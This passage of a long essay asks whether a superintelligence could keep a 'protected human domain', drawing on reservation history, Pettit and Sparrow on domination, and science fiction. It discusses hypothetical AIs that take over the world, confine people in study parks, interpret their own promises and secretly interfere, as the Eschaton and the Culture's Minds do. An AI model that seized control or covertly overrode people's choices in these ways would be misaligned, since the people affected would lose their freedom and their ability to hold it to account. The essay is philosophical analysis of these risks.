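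Part of the dispute is arithmetic. Suppose that accidental contact kills half a group and planned contact kills 5%. Both figures are invented, though the first is close to what happened to the Nahua of Peru after loggers reached them in 1984. Planned contact then saves lives on average if the chance of accidental contact is above

0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1

or one in ten. Walker and Hill think the chance is far higher than that. Their critics think that guarding the land can lower it, and that in practice planned contact would kill many more than 5%. In 2014 a group came out of the forest in the Brazilian state of Acre after attackers had killed many of their relatives. They caught influenza, a FUNAI medical team treated them, and they all survived. That supports Walker and Hill on what good medicine can do. It also supports their critics on why people flee, since these people might have stayed where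 they were if somebody had kept the attackers out.

The calculation leaves out what the people want, and asking them requires the contact in dispute. A protected domain would not have this problem at first, because its founders would know what they were refusing, but their great-grandchildren might not. A superintelligence, which would be better able than anyone else to make the border fail, could then argue almost word for word as Walker and Hill do that the border was bound to fail one day and that a careful meeting now would be kinder than a disaster later.

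### Dangers that would remain

Gold in Georgia, farmland in Oklahoma and timber in the Amazon all drew outsiders onto land that governments had promised to leave alone. The stronger side often agreed to a reserve while it thought the land was poor or remote, then changed its mind when it found something valuable there or built a railway. Protected human domains would face almost the same danger from a superintelligence, which would keep inventing and might find a use for some common part of the Earth's crust that nobody values today. No discovery of a valuable resource has tested India's policy of leaving North Sentinel Island alone.

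Much of the pressure on the reservations came from private settlers whom the government could not restrain or did not want to. A single AI would have no land-hungry citizens, and it could probably stop its own machines from crossing a border far more reliably than India can stop fishermen from entering a no-contact zone. A breach would then be a deliberate choice rather than a gradual drift. If many AIs existed, with companies or subordinate agents of their own, these could encroach as the settlers did. The promise would also need to bind all of them, unlike the treaties that Washington signed, which Georgia never accepted as binding.

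Disease killed people whom nobody had meant to harm. Machines do not catch influenza, but they could carry germs in on their surfaces, and after a few centuries behind a closed border the inhabitants might have little resistance to infections common among humans outside. They might similarly be defenceless against superintelligent persuasion if they were not used to it, though most of the effect of present chatbots on people's opinions wears off within months, unlike the damage done by smallpox.

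The stronger side's power to interpret its own promise seems the most dangerous of these mechanisms for a domain. American judges at least belonged to a separate branch of government and sometimes ruled against the other branches. An AI that made the promise, judged disputes over it and held the military power would have no judge who could issue a ruling like *McGirt*, unless its builders had included one and found a way to keep it independent.

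### Protections that depend on being human

Distance protected North Sentinel and, for a while, the Creek. Earth would not be remote from a superintelligence, which would probably start there. A domain on another planet might be remote, but only until the AI's industry reached it, and that could happen much faster than the railways spread across the Mississippi.

Trade also protected the tribes for a time. Johnson wrote that Britain had left the Cherokee alone because their trade was worth more to it than their territory. That reason for leaving them alone disappeared once cotton land became more valuable and the deerskin trade declined, much as the reason for keeping horses disappeared in Yudkowsky's example.

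Outside advocates helped protect reservations and no-contact zones. The missionary Samuel Worcester went to prison for the Cherokee, and lawyers carried the Creek's case to Washington. Staff of FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, have risked their lives in the Amazon, where a former official, Bruno Pereira, and the British journalist Dom Phillips were murdered in 2022. These advocates belonged to the stronger society, so they could shame it, vote in it or sue it. They could also imagine being in the weaker people's position. Humans living outside a protected domain might speak for it, but that would help only if the AI cared what they thought. Other AIs might also speak for it, though nobody knows whether any would want to.

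The tribes also learned to use the stronger side's institutions. All Native Americans have been American citizens since 1924, and the tribes hire lawyers who are as good as the state's. This was possible because people on both sides were about equally intelligent, and because the United States usually obeys its own courts, though often late. People inside a domain could hardly master a legal system that superintelligences had written for one another, so they would have to rely on a text short enough for humans to read.

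Human societies also change their policies because the people in them die. Allotment lasted 47 years, and by 1934 most of those who had voted for it were dead or out of office. By 2020, when the Supreme Court rejected Oklahoma's claim, all the justices of 1903 had been replaced. An AI that lived for millions of years with fixed goals might never break its promises for the reasons Congress did, but if it adopted a policy like allotment, there would be no younger generation to repeal it.

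## Zoo, reservation or sovereign state: dignity inside the domain

Marshall's phrase "domestic dependent nation" placed the Cherokee somewhere between a sovereign people and a ward. People that a superintelligence left alone would also need a name for their status, and commentators usually compare them to animals. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if humans were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that people would want this, because the family pet is looked after all the time.

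Others use the comparison as a warning. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI systems could reshape the world and leave humanity surviving as a protected curiosity, much like zoo animals. That November, Kokotajlo said in Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that he did not expect everyone to be dead within a couple of years, but did expect people to lose control to AIs with the wrong goals unless AI companies slowed down a great deal. He and the other guest, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people and how much it matters that present AIs mostly seem nice.

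In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that whether a superintelligence would be nice is the wrong question, because even one that loved people would leave them unfree.

### A kind master

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if nobody could, at will, stop them from doing what they want. This is stricter than the common view that people are free if nobody does stop them. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment. Pettit calls this domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when the people subject to it have no control over it, even if it is neither random nor cruel.

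Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

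Sparrow argues that a superintelligence would dominate people because it would have the capacity to interfere in their choices, even if it never did, and they could not control it.

Sparrow considers several ways to avoid this problem. The AI might interfere only for people's own good, but so does a benevolent dictator. It might ask people what they want and carry out their wishes, like a civil service. Sparrow grants that this has some merit, but a free people must also be able to remove its government, and nobody could remove a superintelligence. Finally, the AI might be one that could never act against human interests because its design made it unable to want to. Sparrow thinks this would preserve human freedom, but he doubts that anyone could impose such limits, and he is unsure whether a mind with so many wants ruled out would still count as an agent.

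The argument also applies to a protected human domain, because Pettit's definition concerns what the AI could do, while the guarantee covers only what it will do. If the AI can cross the border whenever it chooses, the inhabitants are like the horse, even after five hundred years without a visit.

Pettit argues that a low chance of interference is not enough for freedom, because if it were, people could free themselves by charming their masters into interfering less. On this view, an AI's capacity to interfere matters even if its promise not to is very reliable. Inhabitants who suspected that the AI spared them because it found them interesting would also have an incentive to charm it, and might keep up customs because these seemed to please it. Sparrow similarly expects people to pander to a friendly AI as dogs do to their owners.

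The better reply is that, by the same argument, nobody has ever been free. Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that a large enough group of anyone's fellow citizens could always join forces against them, which is enough to make them unfree by Pettit's standard. One answer is that a million citizens have to find each other, agree and act before they can oppress anyone, and any of these steps can fail, whereas a lone superintelligence needs nobody's cooperation. This is a difference of degree, but Pettit holds that domination varies both in its intensity and in how many choices it covers.

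Domination comes in degrees, so a domain can aim to reduce it. If the AI's nearest machines were ten light years away, news of an election would take ten years to reach them and any response would take at least another ten, so the AI could not overturn the result within twenty years. It could still interfere at will with the inhabitants' long-term plans, but not with this year's budget. Chips held in escrow, or rival AIs with an interest in keeping each other out, would also reduce this power, though neither looks very dependable.

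Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider researching AI at all, but that advice applies only before anyone builds a superintelligence. Once one exists, every remaining future includes domination, and his argument gives no way to rank them. A well-run zoo and a self-governing Earth both fail his test, though most people would strongly prefer one to the other.

### Luck's comparison with God

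Luck accepts much of this. He puts God in the place of the AI and considers what follows. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore also perfectly good. This God must be able to intervene in the world but need never have done so.

Sparrow's reasons all seem to apply to God. God's goodness does not put his power under human control, and people could not remove him. They also could not look him in the eye as equals, which is Pettit's informal test for whether one person dominates another. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently want God not to exist. Luck expects this to trouble people he calls pro-theists, who would like there to be a God whether or not they believe in one.

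Luck compares God with a friendly AI to challenge the premise that links such an AI to domination, but he finds no relevant difference between the two and so doesn't refute it. He does weaken one of Sparrow's side arguments, that a mind with hardwired limits might not be an agent. Most people cannot form a real desire to torture a child for fun, and God cannot want anything immoral, yet nobody concludes that they aren't agents.

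Luck finally rejects the simplest premise, that people should want to be free. He imagines two futures in which AI makes humans rich, decadent and frightened, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or enslave all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops them. The second AI dominates humanity, but Luck thinks it is clearly the better one. He proposes that people should want to be free, but not so free "that we cannot be dominated for the right reasons", which he calls being optimally rather than maximally free.

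Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because removing every unchecked power parents have would deprive children of the care and closeness they need. Luck uses this only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He does not claim that adults are like children, though he notes that someone could make that claim.

Luck's story about the aliens supports only an AI that protects outsiders from humans, and a guarantee could allow for that with a narrow exception, like the one that bars people from building a rival superintelligence. Only his example of the parents supports an AI that corrects what people do to themselves, and he declines to press it.

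God is good by definition, whereas an AI is friendly only if its builders succeeded, and they might be wrong about that for a long time. Luck does not discuss this difference. A person can consistently welcome a perfectly good God and be unwilling to live under a machine that merely appears good. The machine also differs from God in that people decide whether to build it.

Luck's ideal dominator would give a protected domain's inhabitants as much freedom as possible and interfere only when interfering was right. The AI itself would interpret the exceptions, so the value of this guarantee would depend entirely on its judgement, and Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. His reply succeeds against the claim that domination is always bad enough to rule out a friendly AI, but it gives the inhabitants no way to tell whether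 their own domination is acceptable.

### Wild animals as sovereigns

Some philosophers think that beings with no power to resist can still be sovereign, which would considerably strengthen the case for human sovereignty inside a protected domain. The main example is *Zoopolis* (2011), in which Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka apply political theory to animals. They think domesticated animals should count as fellow citizens, animals such as pigeons and rats that live among people without belonging to their society should be something like resident foreigners, and wild animals should be sovereign over the places where they live.

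Donaldson and Kymlicka contrast sovereignty with stewardship, the usual model for a wildlife reserve, in which a steward protects the animals but keeps the authority to manage them. Under sovereignty, people who enter the forest are like visitors to a foreign country and have no right to rearrange it. In Donaldson and Kymlicka's view, sovereignty depends on whether a community can cope with the challenges it normally faces, as deer do when they feed themselves and raise their young. It does not require a parliament or a legal code, and European empires used the absence of such institutions to excuse seizing Indigenous land. Outsiders may still help if doing so leaves the community able to run its own life, for example by deflecting a meteor.

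The argument in *Zoopolis* for the sovereignty of wild animals applies far more easily to humans in a domain than to deer, because humans can say what they want, read a treaty and complain when somebody breaks it. A superintelligence that accepted this argument would have no grounds for managing the Earth as a reserve.

Donaldson and Kymlicka don't see predation and scarcity as signs of failure, because they think wild animals are suited to those conditions. A superintelligent AI might not accept this reasoning. The philosopher Oscar Horta objected that most wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully. A cod lays millions of eggs, and in a stable population only about two of them, on average, become adults that replace their parents. If a human country lost its young at anything like that rate, its neighbours would call it a failed state and send help. The same disagreement could arise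 over people. About 60 million humans die every year, mostly from ageing and disease. The inhabitants of a protected domain may think of this as the ordinary human condition, but an AI that could prevent nearly all of these deaths might take Horta's side and see them as a sign of failure.

A further worry is that a sovereign who can neither defend nor negotiate a border is sovereign in name only. The deer keep their forest because humans let them, and the human representatives who speak for them decide what they want. On this view, the sovereignty Donaldson and Kymlicka describe is well-behaved human stewardship.

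The objection is right about power but wrong to equate it with sovereignty. The Soviet Union occupied and annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and they could not reverse this for half a century. The United States and many other governments never recognised the annexation, and Latvian and Lithuanian diplomats kept working in Washington. When the three countries regained independence in 1991, they could claim to be restoring states that had never legally ended. Their claim had survived without the power to enforce it, but it had depended on recognition by other powerful states. Sovereignty includes recognition by outsiders, and a domain facing a single superintelligence would have only one outsider whose recognition mattered.

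### Telling a zoo from a state

If every domain is dominated to some degree and sovereignty depends on recognition, we have to classify a domain as a zoo, a reservation or a sovereign state by the terms on which people live there. Five questions separate these cases fairly well.

**Who drew the border?** A zoo's keeper builds the enclosure, while a state's people usually have some part in setting its borders. This is the weakest of the five questions, because a country can be a state without having drawn its own borders. Colonial powers drew most of Africa's borders, and in 1964 the newly independent states agreed to keep them because reopening the matter would have started wars.

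Being able to change an arrangement matters more than who drew it up. The African governments could have decided otherwise. The Kiowa had a right on paper to refuse any change, but Congress overrode it.

If people cannot leave a protected domain, it is a zoo when outsiders confine them and a tyranny when their own government does. East Germany, for example, shot people who tried to cross its border and was still a state.

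Inhabitants who don't know the true terms of their domain can't have agreed to them. For example, people might believe they live on an independent planet when they actually live in an exhibit.

Zoos usually treat their animals kindly, so kind treatment doesn't show whose purposes a place serves. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because his genes were already common in the European breeding programme. The programme existed to keep a population going, and Marius's own life counted for little in it. In 1906 the Bronx Zoo exhibited Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo, in its monkey house. For part of the time he could walk around the grounds, with crowds following him. Black clergymen protested until the zoo let him go, and they did not need to show that it had starved or beaten him.

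The table applies the questions to three imaginary domains. A domain scores 2 on a question if the answer favours the inhabitants, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it does not.

In the *honest park*, an AI that has taken over the world keeps ten million people on a large island because it wants to study them. It feeds them well and answers their questions truthfully, but lets nobody out. In the *granted Earth*, the AI takes the rest of the solar system and tells people they may keep their planet, because it is fond of them as they are. It stays away, explains the terms and receives anyone who wants to leave. In the *negotiated Earth*, people settle the terms with the AI while they can still switch it off, and neither side may change the terms alone.

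| Question | Honest park | Granted Earth | Negotiated Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drew the border? | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Who may change it? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Can people leave? | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Do they know the true terms? | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Whose purposes does it serve? | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The negotiated Earth loses a point on changes because the AI can refuse them, so a later generation might be bound by terms its ancestors accepted. It loses another on the terms because they cover the AI's conduct outside the border as well as inside it, and the inhabitants may have no way to check. The other two domains get full marks on the terms only because their descriptions stipulate that the AI is telling the truth.

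The totals should not carry much weight, because whether people know the true terms affects all the other answers. If the AI of the granted Earth were lying about what lay outside, people might decline to leave because of the lie, and their right to go would mean little. The captives of Tegmark's zookeeper at least know that they are captives. A domain that scored 8 in total but 0 on knowing the true terms would be worse than its total suggested.

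The question of whose purposes the domain serves is the hardest to answer from inside, because it depends on what the AI wants. A conflict between the AI's wishes and the inhabitants' would give some evidence. Suppose the people of the granted Earth vote to flood a valley, and the AI has been enjoying a dialect that only the valley's villagers speak. If it lets the dam go ahead, that would suggest the planet exists for its inhabitants. If it raises objections about heritage, that would suggest it values having people around only in the condition in which it found them, much as a zookeeper might value pandas. Nobody could be sure of the answer until such a conflict arose, which might not happen for centuries, so the granted Earth scores only 1 on this question.

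A reservation would fall somewhere between the granted Earth and the negotiated one, depending on the date. The Creek treaty of 1832 would score nearly as well on paper as a treaty between states, but the same reservation in 1900, with its courts abolished and its common land divided, would score almost nothing. None of the five questions covers what the inhabitants could do if the other side broke the terms, and all three imaginary domains would score 0 on that. Sparrow would still call the people of the negotiated Earth pets, although it is the closest of the three to a state.

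### A good life behind the border

One objection to Sparrow is that human dignity depends on what people do with their lives and how they treat one another. On this view, an unused power beyond the border is no more degrading than an asteroid that might hit the Earth.

Most people who ever lived had rulers who could kill them more or less at will, and they still raised families, argued about justice and built cathedrals. People are also dominated daily by others much closer to them. A worker who has to laugh at the boss's jokes, or a wife who needs her husband's permission to go out, might gain far more from good laws inside the domain than from any change in the AI's powers. Sparrow mentions women and employees as people who already know what it is to live at someone else's whim. Their experience supports his diagnosis, but it also suggests that most of the harm comes from domination by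 other humans.

The people of North Sentinel Island are a stronger example. India could land there at any time, and the islanders would score 0 on the question about true terms, since they probably don't know that there are any. Yet calling the island a zoo seems plainly wrong, because its people fish, quarrel and bring up children for their own reasons, and nobody watches them for amusement. The Jarawa live on nearby islands under the same government, but a road runs through their forest, and tourists used to ride along it in convoys hoping to see them. Some threw food, and campaigners called the trips human safaris. The two peoples had much the same legal position, so the indignity came from the onlookers.

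An asteroid has no opinions, though, which weakens the comparison. In 1936, after *Pravda* had attacked his music, Dmitri Shostakovich withdrew his Fourth Symphony during rehearsals, and it was not performed until 1961. He still wrote a great deal of magnificent music under a government that could have had him shot, but its domination changed what he wrote and what he let anyone hear. An AI that never praised or criticised anything in the domain would have less of this effect, but some inhabitants would still try to guess what it liked.

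### Standing towards outsiders

The opposite view is that people cannot have full dignity if they can only hope for good treatment and never demand it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg made the case in *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970) by imagining a town, Nowheresville, where people are as kind as anyone could wish but nobody has any rights. Its inhabitants receive gifts, sympathy and help, but they can't claim any of it as their due or complain of being wronged when it stops. Feinberg thought having rights is what lets people look others in the eye, an image that Pettit later made into his test.

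A territory that a kind AI left alone would resemble Nowheresville, Joel Feinberg's imagined society in which people treat each other well but have no rights to claim. A guarantee improves on this even if nobody can enforce it. Once the AI has promised not to cross the border, crossing it wrongs the inhabitants, and they can complain to the AI in terms it has accepted. For this to mean anything, the AI would have to treat their complaints as something it must answer. It might agree to reply in public within a month, give its reasons, and put things right when it has no good ones. The inhabitants could then keep a record of the outcomes. If the AI had won all 4,000 cases over two centuries, they would have reason to suspect that the procedure was unfair.

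This is less than Pettit asks for. His citizens can contest a decision and win, because the government ultimately depends on them. Standing in Feinberg's sense requires only that others recognise the claim. So people in a domain could have standing without freedom, and the guarantee would be worth making for that standing alone, although a sceptic could fairly say that a right the other side may ignore is only a formal courtesy.

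The two ideas of dignity also lead to different designs for a domain. An embassy gives the inhabitants standing and someone to present their claims to, but it also exposes them to outside persuasion, which a closed border would keep out. Anyone who thinks dignity lies in what people do at home should prefer the closed border, while anyone who agrees with Feinberg has a reason to accept the risk of persuasion.

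Bhutan has lived for decades between these positions. In a 1949 treaty, India undertook not to interfere in Bhutan's internal administration, and Bhutan agreed to be guided by India's advice in its foreign relations. Bhutan kept its king, language and laws, and gradually gained standing abroad, joining the United Nations in 1971 with India's support. In 2007 the two governments replaced the treaty with one that dropped the clause about guidance. Bhutan could not have forced the change, but by the time India agreed to it, other countries had been treating Bhutan as a state for more than thirty years. A human domain could easily copy the 1949 treaty, but the improvement in Bhutan's position depended on the existence of other countries.

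## Human preserves in science fiction

Novelists and screenwriters have been imagining humans living beside superintelligences since at least the 1940s. To tell a story, they have to settle details that essayists can leave open, such as who guards the border between them and what happens when someone crosses it.

### Reserves on unwanted land

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a world government grows people in bottles, conditions them to like their place in society and keeps them calm with a drug. It leaves some regions out, including the Savage Reservation in New Mexico, which is slightly larger than mainland France. The reservation's 60,000 inhabitants still have parents, gods and old age. A 60,000-volt fence surrounds it, and anyone born inside must stay there until death. Inspectors visit occasionally, and other visitors need a permit.

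In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, humans run the Savage Reservation and want almost nothing from it. John, who grew up there, later hears in a geography class at Eton that a reservation is land too harsh or too poor in resources to be worth the expense of civilising. He leaves only because a visitor wants to use him to embarrass a superior, and because the World Controller, Mustapha Mond, finds his case scientifically interesting. Unhappy in London, John asks to join the misfits whom the government sends to remote islands, but Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment. John retreats to a lighthouse, where sightseers come to watch him whip himself, and he hangs himself. The reservation's fence is still standing at the end of the novel, so the arrangement works as a border.

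In a 1946 foreword to *Brave New World*, Huxley wrote that he had given John too few choices. A new version, he said, would include a community of exiles and refugees from the world state, living sanely inside the Reservation. Unlike people born there, they would have known both societies and chosen between them. He eventually wrote about a sane society in *Island* (1962), set on the fictional island of Pala. Pala has no harbour, so the Portuguese left it alone, much as the British left North Sentinel alone. But it has oil, and a neighbouring dictator invades to get it.

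The Chinese novelist Cixin Liu imagined a reserve as a trap in *Death's End* (2010). Humans have held off a far stronger alien civilisation by threatening to broadcast its location to others that would destroy it. When the aliens judge that the woman newly put in charge of the broadcast will not send it, they attack, and she does not send it. They order nearly everyone on Earth to move to Australia, then cut off the food supply and suggest that people eat one another. A human starship beyond the aliens' reach saves the survivors by carrying out the original threat.

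In *A few notes on The Culture*, an essay about his invented civilisation, the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks argues that a stronger power can besiege an enclave on a planet, whereas people in self-sufficient ships and habitats are much harder to control. An attacker can still destroy a habitat, but then it loses whatever it wanted from the place. A human domain confined to the Earth has neither advantage. This is a fair argument for spreading a domain over several habitats, although Banks had human states in mind as the besiegers, and a superintelligence might not want anything that a siege would destroy.

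### Guardians with a single rule

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), which has no human reserve, an inventor named Sledge sees his planet destroyed in a war fought with weapons that his discoveries made possible. He then builds robots called humanoids, whose one instruction is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and makes them immune to human control so that nobody can turn them into weapons. The humanoids spread from planet to planet, offering free service to anyone who signs over their property.

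The humanoids then remove whatever might hurt anyone. People may not drive or handle a kitchen knife, and those who stay unhappy get drugs or brain surgery. Sledge tries to destroy the machines' central control but fails, and they operate on him so that he no longer wants to. At the end Underhill, a salesman whose business they have ruined, assures them that he is perfectly happy, because he knows they drug or operate on people who aren't.

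Williamson later said that the atomic bombings had made him worry about inventions that people develop with the best intentions. His story is an extreme case of the no-harm test because the humanoids never break their rule. Better enforcement would not have helped. Only a limit on where the rule applied, or a way to switch it off, would have, and Sledge had ruled out both.

In Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), a superintelligence called the Eschaton appears in the 21st century, and nine-tenths of the Earth's ten billion people vanish in a day. It has scattered them across thousands of light years, with machines that can make almost anything. In the same notice on a monument at each colony, it tells them that it is not their god and forbids them to violate causality. In practice this means they must not build time machines, because someone could use one to prevent the Eschaton from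 ever existing. It punishes offenders by hurling asteroids at their planets or blowing up a star, but otherwise, as the reviewer at Fourmilab puts it, it "usually remained off stage".

The Eschaton is close to a gatekeeper AI, and it lets the colonies govern themselves as they like. Stross shows two weaknesses in this arrangement. The Eschaton punishes offenders by exploding a star, which also kills their neighbours, so every colony has a stake in policing the others. The Eschaton also prefers to avoid such punishments, so it secretly interferes in small ways. It employs a human engineer, Martin Springfield, who plants a 16-microsecond error in a fleet's navigation software to spoil the fleet's plan to arrive before it left. A guarantee against entry would forbid even an agent as polite and discreet as Springfield.

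The Eschaton's rule also does not keep out anyone else. Rochard's World belongs to the New Republic, a state that bans most modern technology to keep everyone in a fixed place in society. The Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploaded minds, drops telephones from orbit and offers people whatever they wish for in return for stories or ideas it has not heard. The economy collapses within days and the government soon after, although the Festival means no harm. Proposals for protected domains generally concentrate on keeping out the AI that signs the guarantee. They seldom address whether it must also turn away visitors like the Festival, or what it should do if the inhabitants want to deal with them.

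### Neighbours who keep their distance

Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) comes closest to the protected human domain that writers on AI have in mind. By 2975 most people are software, living in simulated societies called polises on hardware hidden in safe places. Others live in robot bodies in space and seem to have agreed long ago to leave the Earth to the "fleshers", the biological humans. Polis citizens have little interest in the physical world, so they mostly leave the fleshers alone. The fleshers' domain has lasted for centuries.

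Then an astronomer finds that two neutron stars have collided and that a burst of gamma rays will reach the Earth within four days. Two polis citizens, Yatima and Inoshiro, put on old robot bodies and go to warn a conference of fleshers. They suggest sheltering or, better, uploading. A suspicious delegate persuades many listeners that the warning is a trick to make them upload. The burst wrecks the atmosphere, and over the following years the outsiders visit the starving survivors and offer to upload anyone who will accept.

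The fleshers' suspicion was not stupid. Physicists had expected those stars to orbit each other safely for another seven million years, so the warning rested on an admission that the outsiders' own theory was wrong. One of the remedies on offer was the very thing the fleshers' ancestors had refused. And polis citizens can think about 800 times as fast as fleshers, so one who stayed at home during those four days could have had

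4 × 800 = 3,200 days

or nearly nine years, to prepare an argument. Anyone facing such a speaker would do well to be careful, and in this case being careful was fatal.

The outsiders in Egan's novel respect consent throughout, yet most of the fleshers die. A guarantee that included advance preparation could reduce this danger with little effort. If the inhabitants had gravitational-wave detectors, they could check a warning of the disaster without trusting anyone. Yatima and Inoshiro had once visited a flesher colony near Atlanta out of curiosity, so a few people there already knew them. A strict ban on contact would have prevented even this slight acquaintance.

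In Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), the roles are reversed and humans leave robots alone. Factory robots on the moon Panga became conscious, declined an invitation to live among humans and left for the wilderness, which covers half of the inhabited continent. The humans promised not to follow and to wait for the robots to get in touch. They keep the promise for two centuries, though no one enforces it, until a robot walks up to a monk's campsite to ask what people need.

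The promise on Panga is easier to keep than a superintelligent AI's guarantee to humans would be, because the robots are not much cleverer than the people and neither side wants the other's land. But its rule that only the side that left may resume contact, whenever it likes, is a good one. In a human domain, this would mean that the AI speaks only when asked. The rule would need an exception for disasters, since it would have forbidden Yatima and Inoshiro to deliver their warning.

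### A rule and a calculation

The best-known non-interference rule in fiction is the Prime Directive in *Star Trek*, first mentioned in a 1967 episode. It bars Starfleet, the exploring arm of a federation of planets, from interfering in the natural development of other civilisations. Williamson's humanoids also call their instruction the Prime Directive, but theirs requires constant interference. Viewers knew the *Star Trek* rule only in paraphrase for more than fifty years, until the animated series *Star Trek: Prodigy* showed part of the text.

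The text has two sections. The first covers societies below a set level of development, usually those that cannot yet travel faster than light. Crews may not reveal who they are, mention other worlds, or interfere with these societies' social, cultural or technological development. The second gives less protection to societies that have passed the threshold or already know about outsiders. Crews must study their customs, respect their restrictions and not interfere with their social development, but the section does not ban interfering with their technology. People who had built a superintelligence would know about it, so a protected domain would fall under the weaker section. An AI that followed the rule literally could hand out free cures even if this caused the domain's hospitals to close.

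The first episode to mention the rule also makes an exception to it. On a planet where a computer, Landru, controls everyone's thoughts, Captain Kirk decides that the directive protects only a "living, growing culture", argues the computer into destroying itself and leaves experts behind to rebuild the society. Later writers added many more exceptions. In "Pen Pals" (1989), Captain Picard is ready to let a planet break up until he hears a frightened child calling over the radio and treats her call as a request for help. His crew save the planet, then breach the directive again by erasing the girl's memory of them to hide what they did. In "Homeward" (1994), he receives no such call and is prepared to let a people die as their planet loses its atmosphere. Starfleet has reportedly already let sixty races become extinct.

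A secret order in *Star Trek: Voyager* suspends every other rule, including the Prime Directive, whenever a crew finds a certain molecule that could ruin space travel over a large region. Like the proposed ban on building a rival AI, it puts preventing a danger to everyone above one society's independence. The people subject to it cannot plan for it because they don't know it exists.

Starfleet relies on its captains to apply the Prime Directive to themselves, far from any court. In one episode an investigator accuses Picard of nine violations in less than four years, and he answers that his reports explain them all. Kirk loses his ship for a violation in the film *Star Trek Into Darkness* (2013) but soon gets it back. One would expect roughly the same if an AI interpreted its own promise not to interfere, except that Starfleet has other officers who can complain.

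The Culture, the civilisation in Banks's novels, has no such rule. Its citizens live for centuries without money or work, and superintelligent machines called Minds run nearly everything. A branch called Contact deals with other societies. Contact's secret division, Special Circumstances, is responsible for shaping less advanced ones, according to EBSCO's *The Culture Series by Iain Banks*.

Banks told Roberts (2014), who interviewed him for a doctorate on the novels, that the Culture had to be able to prove, not merely assert, that it was generally doing right, even when it interfered without permission. The justification always involved statistics. He used this idea in "The State of the Art" (1989), in which a Culture ship studies the Earth in 1977. Diziet Sma, one of the crew, wants to intervene because of the planet's famines and nuclear weapons. The ship's Mind recommends leaving the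 Earth alone as a control, so that the Culture can compare it with the worlds it helps. This gives humanity a kind of protected domain without its knowledge.

The Culture's interventions can still end in disaster despite its statistics. In *Look to Windward* (2000), it secretly helps reformers on a planet with a cruel caste system, expecting peaceful change, but causes a civil war that kills billions. The Culture admits responsibility, and some of the survivors plan to massacre its citizens in return. In *Excession* (1996), several Minds secretly lure a brutal species, the Affront, into starting a war so that the Culture will have grounds to crush it. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series* quotes the critic David Pattie's remark that, for the human characters, this plot "is played out over their heads".

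The Culture also benefits from helping others. Banks wrote in his essay that its people would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty, and need Contact's good works "to let them feel vicariously useful". A society that intervenes partly to feel useful is likely to intervene too often, and the statistics that could reveal this come from the Minds. *Star Trek*'s rule leads to too little intervention, since it requires decent officers to watch children die. But an outsider can tell when a captain has broken that rule, whereas nobody outside the Culture could check its statistics.

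### Where the stories agree

| Work | What is set apart | What is forbidden | Who enforces it | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brave New World* | Poor land in New Mexico | Leaving | A human government | It lasts |
| *Island* | Pala | Nothing formal | Nobody | A neighbour invades for oil |
| *Death's End* | Australia | Living almost anywhere else | The aliens | The aliens starve it |
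| "With Folded Hands" | Nothing | Anything risky | The humanoids | Their rule keeps spreading |
| *Singularity Sky* | Scattered colonies | Time machines | The Eschaton | It lasts, but other visitors get in |
| *Diaspora* | The Earth | Apparently, settling there | Nobody | A natural disaster ends it |
| *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* | Wilderness, for robots | Following the robots | Nobody | A robot ends the silence |
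| *Star Trek* | Less developed planets | Interference | Starfleet's captains | Captains keep making exceptions |
| Culture novels | The Earth, for now | Nothing permanently | The Minds | It depends on their statistics |

Characters in these stories tend to bend the rules when a catastrophe approaches. Egan's citizens cross the border to give a warning, and Picard answers the child. Usually nobody has settled beforehand what to do, so the characters decide during the emergency, and they decide badly or too late.

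Third parties are nearly as important. Pala falls to a neighbour, Rochard's World falls to passing strangers, and the fleshers die when two neutron stars collide. No powerful guardian breaks its word in any of these cases, so a guarantee that bound only one AI to stay away would not have saved them.

Agreement among novelists is weak evidence because they borrow from one another and from the same history. Stross had Banks's *Excession* in mind when he was looking for an enemy his characters could not understand. Later writers have linked the Prime Directive to the Vietnam War and the end of colonial rule, and Huxley named his Reservation after real ones. Stories that resemble the histories of the Creek or the Sentinelese are often based on them.

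### What the plots distort

A non-interference rule that everyone obeys makes a dull story. If a captain respected the Prime Directive on 97 planets out of 100 and the show covered only the other three, viewers would see a rule that always failed. Egan similarly leaves the centuries in which the arrangement worked in the background and begins the main action shortly before it ends. *Star Trek* is therefore a good guide to the kinds of case that strain such a rule, but not to how often they would arise.

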